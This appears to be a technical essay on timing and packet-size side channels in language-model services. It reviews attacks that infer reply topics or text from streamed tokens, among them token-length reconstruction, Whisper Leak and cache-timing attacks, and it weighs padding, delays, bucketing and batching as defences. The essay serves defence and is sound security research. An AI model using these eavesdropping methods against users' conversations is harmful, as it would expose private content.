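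2. The secret changes the response time by more than the noise, including the natural variation in how much the model writes. A difference of at least 3.3 standard deviations is enough for a single look.
3. If the difference is smaller, the observer can collect enough measurements before the secret, the cache or the load changes.
4. The observer has only a few candidate secrets to choose between, and knows roughly how long each would take. Four possible takeover targets with different planning times meet this condition, while an unrestricted search for the text of a plan does not.
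5. A probable answer is worth having. A trader can profit from being right 60% of the time, but a thief who needs an exact password gains nothing from a guess that cannot be checked.

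## What padding, delay and batching hide, and what they cost

An operator that can't stop observers from measuring its planner can still try to make the measurements uninformative. Padding does this by making different cases look alike from outside. Adding dummy data to a message hides its size, and adding a wait before the reply hides how long the work took, so hiding both requires both kinds of padding.

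### Padding that hides only size

The token-length attack shows how much an eavesdropper can learn from sizes alone. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) found that many AI assistants exposed the length of every token because they sent each one as soon as it was ready. But nearly 800,000 sentences fit "She has a ___ and a ___" when the missing words are a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. The researchers therefore trained one language model to predict a likely opening sentence from a list of lengths, and another to reconstruct each later sentence using the previous one as context.

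The published paper reports that the attack inferred the topic of 53% of replies and accurately reconstructed 27%, but its detailed results show that these figures apply only to the opening part of each reply. Over whole replies, the attack inferred the topic 38% of the time and came close to the exact wording 9% of the time. Success on openings fell to 28% when the topics differed from those in the training data. Cloudflare's post gives 55% and 29% instead of 53% and 27%, probably from an earlier version of the paper, since the post appeared five months before the published one.

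Cloudflare responded by adding a field called "p" to every streamed message and filling it with a random number of characters. In its example, the token "Port" produced a packet of length 95 before padding, and "ug" produced one of length 93. The random strings in the example run from 2 to 37 characters, so a difference of two in packet length no longer reveals which token is longer.

The padding field doesn't affect when messages leave the server. If the service sends one token per message, an eavesdropper can still count the tokens, measure the gaps between them and time the whole reply. A 200-token plan still produces 200 messages, and the last one leaves when the planner finishes.

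Size padding can also fail if it is applied to each token separately. Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length and could still identify more than half of the queries. Packet sizes still varied because speculative decoding changes how many tokens a packet holds, so the operator has to pad the whole packet.

### Constant response times and random delays

The most direct way to hide planning time is to deliver every plan after the same delay. If the operator chooses 80 seconds, a plan that is ready after 4.5 seconds waits another 75.5. The delay has to be long enough for unusually slow plans, because an attacker can tell that a late plan was slow. Yan and Zhang faced this problem when they delayed cached replies to look like uncached ones. They set the target at the 97th percentile of uncached response times instead of the average. This made replies slower, but methods that added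 less delay left differences among the slowest replies that an attacker could exploit.

Meeting deadlines precisely is also difficult. Sun and Xiao ran a language model's main calculations on a GPU and released the results at fixed intervals. The GPU ran faster after a short idle period, so it missed fewer deadlines when a cache hit had reduced its work. With intervals 2% longer than a normal step, an attacker still had an advantage of 0.55. Intervals 5% longer hid the difference in the first test, but a repeat found leaks of 0.19 to 0.57 at nominal margins of 3%, 5% and 7%, caused by variations of about ten microseconds in the release timer. Such small variations matter less to an observer distinguishing plans that differ by seconds.

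A random delay is easier to add because the operator doesn't need to know how long the slowest plan will take. Suppose routine plans take 4.5 seconds, moderate ones take 16.5, and the operator holds each for a random time between 0 and 60 seconds. This adds 30 seconds to the average wait. Even so, any plan that arrives in less than 16.5 seconds must be routine, and one routine plan in five does. If the planner repeats the same goal, the observer can also average the delays. They have a standard deviation of 17.3 seconds, so the sample-size rule gives:

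$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.645 \times 17.3}{12}\right)^2 \approx 22.5$$

The observer needs 23 measurements to tell the two kinds of plan apart with 5% error.

An attacker who times its own requests doesn't have to wait for the planner to repeat a goal. In Sun and Xiao's cache attack, one cache hit moves a group of the attacker's requests forward by the same amount, so the attacker can average over the group. KVGov, a proposed defence, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. On an idle server, this still left the attacker with an advantage of almost 0.99 for matches of 1,024 tokens or more. Reducing that advantage to 0.1 took random delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the attack, which was 9 to 16 times the shift they had to hide.

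### Bucketing

Bucketing holds each reply until the next of a few fixed delays has passed. With k release times, an observer can distinguish at most k durations, so one reply reveals at most log₂ k bits, which is one bit for two release times and two bits for four. This limit holds even if the same goal takes a different time on every run, as long as no reply leaves between release times.

Repeated measurements can reveal more. Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure And Efficient Countermeasure Against Timing Attacks*, proved a limit for an attacker who measures a system n times to learn a fixed key but doesn't know the messages it processes:

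$$k \log_2(n+1) \text{ bits}$$

The attacker learns how often each of the k release times occurred in n measurements. Each count is a whole number from 0 to n, so there are at most (n + 1)ᵏ possible sets of counts. With two release times and 1,000 measurements, the attacker learns at most about 20 bits, compared with up to 1,000 bits at one bit per reply.

Köpf and Dürmuth's limit applies to a single secret in a system whose running time depends only on its inputs. A planner meets neither condition, because its goals change and it can write plans of different lengths for the same goal. Each new plan can reveal up to log₂ k bits about a new goal, so a long series of plans may leak much more than the limit for a single secret.

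Buckets can also make a small timing difference easier to see. Suppose plans can be released only at 20 or 80 seconds, and an attacker can lengthen the planner's task until it normally finishes after 19.95 seconds. If a secret then adds a tenth of a second, the plan misses the first release and arrives a minute later. Sun and Xiao describe the same problem with caches, where an attacker can time a request so that a cache hit moves its reply into an earlier bucket. An operator can make this harder by preventing outsiders from adding work to the planner, but if the planner reads incoming email, outsiders can add work by sending it messages.

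### Predictive mitigation

With a fixed set of release times, the operator must decide in advance how long plans might take. Predictive mitigation instead adjusts the schedule as the system runs. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a separate program that delays a system's outputs to keep leakage through their timing within any chosen limit. The program releases outputs at predicted times and changes the schedule only when an output isn't ready.

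For example, the operator could start by delivering every plan after 20 seconds. The first time a plan misses that deadline, the operator delivers it and all later plans after 80 seconds. Over 1,000 plans, an observer learns only which plan caused the change, if any did. There are 1,001 possibilities, so the delivery times reveal at most about 10 bits in total. If the operator returned to 20 seconds after each slow plan, the observer could pick out every slow plan.

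Reducing leakage this way adds a lot of delay when slow plans are fairly common. If one plan in 20 takes more than 20 seconds, the change will probably come within the first few dozen plans, and every later plan will take 80 seconds. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, reduce this delay by basing predictions on any information that is already public. A planner could keep separate schedules for travel bookings and financial reviews if observers already know which kind of task it has received.

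A limit on the total leak protects some secrets less than others. The ten bits could include the one fact an observer wants, such as when the company first requested a long plan. Sun and Xiao make this objection to using predictive mitigation against cache attacks, where a single bit reveals whether someone sent a text.

They also calculated the delay it adds by replaying recorded timings. On an idle server, the method's guarantee kept the attacker's advantage below 0.1 for matches of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but replies after a cache hit came 10–12 milliseconds later than with separate caches. On a busy server, the guarantee reached that level in only two of eight tests, with replies more than half a second later. Separate caches therefore gave stronger protection and faster replies. Isolating a planner from other tenants doesn't hide its total response time, however, because the component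 that receives the plan can still measure it.

### The cost for three kinds of plan

The earlier example had a planner that takes 4.5, 16.5 or 60.5 seconds. Routine plans make up 70% of the total, moderate plans 25% and complex plans 5%. Without protection, the average response time is:

$$0.70 \times 4.5 + 0.25 \times 16.5 + 0.05 \times 60.5 = 10.3 \text{ s}$$

The table compares several release rules. The last column gives the chance that a plan is complex if it arrives at the latest permitted time.

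| Release rule | Average time | Average leak | Chance that the latest arrivals are complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as ready | 10.3 s | 1.08 bits | 100% |
| At 5, 20 or 80 s | 12.5 s | 1.08 bits | 100% |
| At 20 or 80 s | 23.0 s | 0.29 bits | 100% |
| At 5 or 80 s | 27.5 s | 0.88 bits | 17% |
| Always at 80 s | 80.0 s | 0 bits | 5% |

Using three release times adds about two seconds of delay and hides nothing in this example, because each kind of plan gets its own release time. It would still help somewhat on a real planner, where plans of the same kind vary in length, because an observer could no longer tell a routine plan of 150 tokens from one of 200.

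Releasing plans at 20 or 80 seconds removes almost three quarters of the average leak by hiding the difference between routine and moderate plans. It still reveals every complex plan, so it is useless to a company that wants to conceal a takeover bid. Releasing plans at 5 or 80 seconds leaks three times as many bits on average but conceals the bid better, because five out of six plans released at 80 seconds are moderate. The operator should therefore choose release times according to which plans it needs to hide, even if other times would leak less on average.

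Only padding every plan to the same constant time hides the kind of plan completely, and it makes the average plan almost eight times slower. The delays add up when one plan has to wait for another. A project that needs one complex plan, two moderate plans and one routine plan in sequence takes 98 seconds without this protection and 320 seconds with it.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what it delays. The takeover example put the value of a defence that removes 80% of the risk at up to $16,000 a year. If the planner writes 20 plans an hour all year, releasing them at 5 or 80 seconds adds about 837 hours of waiting. Assuming this removes 80% of the risk, it is worth doing only if an hour of waiting costs the company less than about $19. The constant rule adds about 3,400 hours, which lowers the break-even cost to under $5 an hour. The waits need not use extra computing power, since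 the planner can start the next task while a finished plan waits. They are probably acceptable when the planner runs overnight, but too expensive when they keep an employee waiting.

### Grouping tokens and replies

A service can also reveal less by sending several tokens in one message, because an eavesdropper then sees fewer message sizes and fewer gaps between messages. When OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs, Weiss and colleagues inferred the topic of 17.7% of response openings, compared with 38% on the ChatGPT website at times when it didn't group tokens.

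Grouping leaves the total size of each group visible. *NetEcho* (2025) adds that models often produce tokens at a steady rate, so an eavesdropper can try to estimate how many tokens a message contains. Small groups also barely hide the length of the whole reply. At 50 tokens a second, groups of five arrive every tenth of a second. An observer could misjudge when the plan ended by a tenth of a second, far too little to confuse a 4.5-second plan with a 16.5-second one.

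Sending the complete plan in one message hides every gap between tokens, but not how long the plan took. To hide that, the operator could hold several finished plans and release them together. Suppose eight customers' plans start at the same moment and are all released when the last one is ready. The average wait rises to 30.6 seconds, assuming that running them together doesn't slow the planner. About a third of the groups contain a complex plan, so a customer who waits 60.5 seconds has only a 15% chance of having requested one. But batching creates a new leak, because a customer who requested a routine plan and waited 60.5 seconds learns that someone else in the group requested a complex one.

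The batching that model servers already use doesn't provide this protection, because continuous batching still sends each reply as soon as it is finished. An operator has to release replies in groups as well as compute them in groups, and each group has to mix sensitive plans with ordinary ones.

### Measured protection for network traffic

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against Whisper Leak, their attack for inferring conversation topics. The scores below are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was very vulnerable and the defences worked unusually badly on it. Guessing would score about 50%.

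| Defence | Host | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
| Groups of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less frequent updates |
| Dummy packets at random times | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The attack remained accurate under all three defences. McDonald and Bar Or collected new traffic to test padding but simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. They suggest that much of the information that still leaked despite padding came from timing and the total amount of data.

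Grouping worked much better on most of the other models they tested, where five tokens per message removed most of the risk. They don't know why GPT-4o mini was different. Services that already group tokens also gave mixed results. The attack scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message, and 83.5% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55. Every group in the simulation had the same number of tokens, but group sizes on a live service may vary with generation speed, which could give the attacker an extra clue.

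McDonald and Bar Or tested only one of the three defences, dummy packets, against timing alone. The table gives the attack's scores before and after they added the packets.

| Model and host | Times alone | Sizes alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 83.6% → 75.9% | 86.6% → 83.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 82.2% → 81.7% | 81.0% → 81.7% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 79.6% → 75.9% | 98.2% → 93.8% |
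| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 70.4% → 66.7% | 90.0% → 72.1% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 64.4% → 64.6% | 95.3% → 88.6% |

The packets protected three of these five models better against size attacks than against timing attacks, and gave Gemini no useful protection. An operator mainly worried about timing would gain little protection by doubling or tripling its traffic.

Wei and colleagues tested padding and grouping against their attack on speculative decoding, which uses packet sizes to identify which of 50 medical questions a user asked. Padding every packet's text to 1,024 bytes reduced the attack's accuracy to 2%, the same as guessing, but made the text 230 times larger. Total traffic would grow by less, because each packet also carries other data. If each packet carried 91 bytes of other data, as in Cloudflare's example, total traffic would grow about twelvefold.

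Adding up to 48 random bytes added less overhead, at five to eight times the original text size. It reduced the attack's accuracy almost to chance on two of the speculative-decoding methods. On REST, which copies its guesses from stored text, accuracy fell only from 100% to 27%, because the size patterns were too regular for random padding to hide.

Grouping the output of 20 decoding rounds added no data. Accuracy fell from 65% to 9% and from 49% to 11% on the first two methods, but remained at 52% on REST. If a round takes 60 milliseconds, the reader sees new text every 1.2 seconds. Wei and colleagues also suggest splitting each group into single tokens and sending them at even intervals. After a round that produced several tokens, the server would have to hold some back so that the number of packets didn't reveal how many there were. They haven't tested this method, which would lose some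 of the speed gained from speculative decoding.

An operator could hide packet sizes and timing by sending packets of one size at a constant rate. *Pacer*, by Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, applies a similar idea to cloud computing in general. It controls a customer's traffic from outside the customer's virtual machine, so that packet times and sizes don't depend on secrets. Carlini and Nasr report that several defences can completely prevent their timing attacks.

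In the planner example, the server could send 50 equal-sized packets a second for 80 seconds, or 4,000 packets per plan, whatever the plan's length. An unprotected planner that sends each token separately uses 490 packets on average, so the number of packets rises about eightfold.

### What providers have deployed

The defences providers have described mostly hide size. Weiss and colleagues notified the affected companies in February 2024, and most fixed the problem within a month. Perplexity, WriteSonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not respond to repeated messages over six weeks. The fixes for Whisper Leak came between August and October 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft added random-length text to each message, much as Cloudflare had done. McDonald and Bar Or don't describe what Mistral and xAI changed.

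Google, Anthropic and Alibaba group tokens, but McDonald and Bar Or think the companies probably do so to reduce the number of messages or screen updates. A company that groups tokens for efficiency could stop without realising that it has removed a defence. None of the three appears to have announced a constant response time or fixed release times for its language models. An operator that wants to hide how long its planner works should assume it has to add the delay itself.

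### The loss of streaming

People like streamed replies because they can start reading before the model has finished. They lose that benefit if the service holds the whole reply to keep its response time constant. This is a serious drawback when a planner writes to a person, who might otherwise notice a mistake in the first few steps and stop the planner early.

Holding the plan until it is complete is less of a drawback when another program receives it. If that program needs the whole plan before it can begin, the operator can send the plan as one message without slowing anything down. But if the program can start on the first step while the planner writes the rest, holding the plan makes the whole job slower.

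Streaming can also continue if the only observer is an eavesdropper. The planner sends real tokens at a constant rate as it produces them, then sends dummy packets until the 80 seconds are over. The recipient can decrypt the packets and discard the dummies, so it has the complete routine plan after 4.5 seconds. This protection fails if the recipient acts in a way the eavesdropper can see, such as calling an outside tool straight away. The recipient can also still measure how long the plan took.

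### Delayed replies on a busy processor

Delaying a reply doesn't change when the GPU does the work. If the server finishes a routine plan after 4.5 seconds but holds the reply until 80 seconds, the GPU still stops working on the plan at 4.5 seconds. A neighbour that times its own small requests can detect that moment. To hide it, the operator would have to keep the GPU busy with dummy work for the remaining 75.5 seconds, which would raise the average GPU time per plan from about 10 seconds to 80.

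Sun and Xiao prove that if no customer can detect another customer's cached text in any way, then no customer can benefit from it either. A provider could still skip the repeated work and save some energy, but it would have to release every reply as late as if it had done all the work. An operator worried about leaks between tenants would usually do better to give them separate caches or processors, and to use delay only against observers who see the finished reply.

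### Timing as evidence about a provider

Customers also use timing to check what providers do with their requests. In a 2024 audit, Gu and colleagues used response times as evidence of cache sharing. They also suggested delaying cached replies to make them look uncached. A provider that did this could keep sharing its cache and saving GPU time, and a later audit of response times might find nothing. If every reply took the same time, customers might also find it harder to notice that a provider had moved them to a smaller model.

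This objection applies mainly to defences that delay the reply. Random-length fields and dummy packets confuse an eavesdropper, but the customer can still decrypt the reply and time its real tokens. Where a delay is necessary, the provider could give each customer a record of the actual processing times. The record would help customers find faults, but a dishonest provider could falsify it. An outside auditor could test the service with the delays turned off, though customers would need assurance that the auditor had tested the same system they use.
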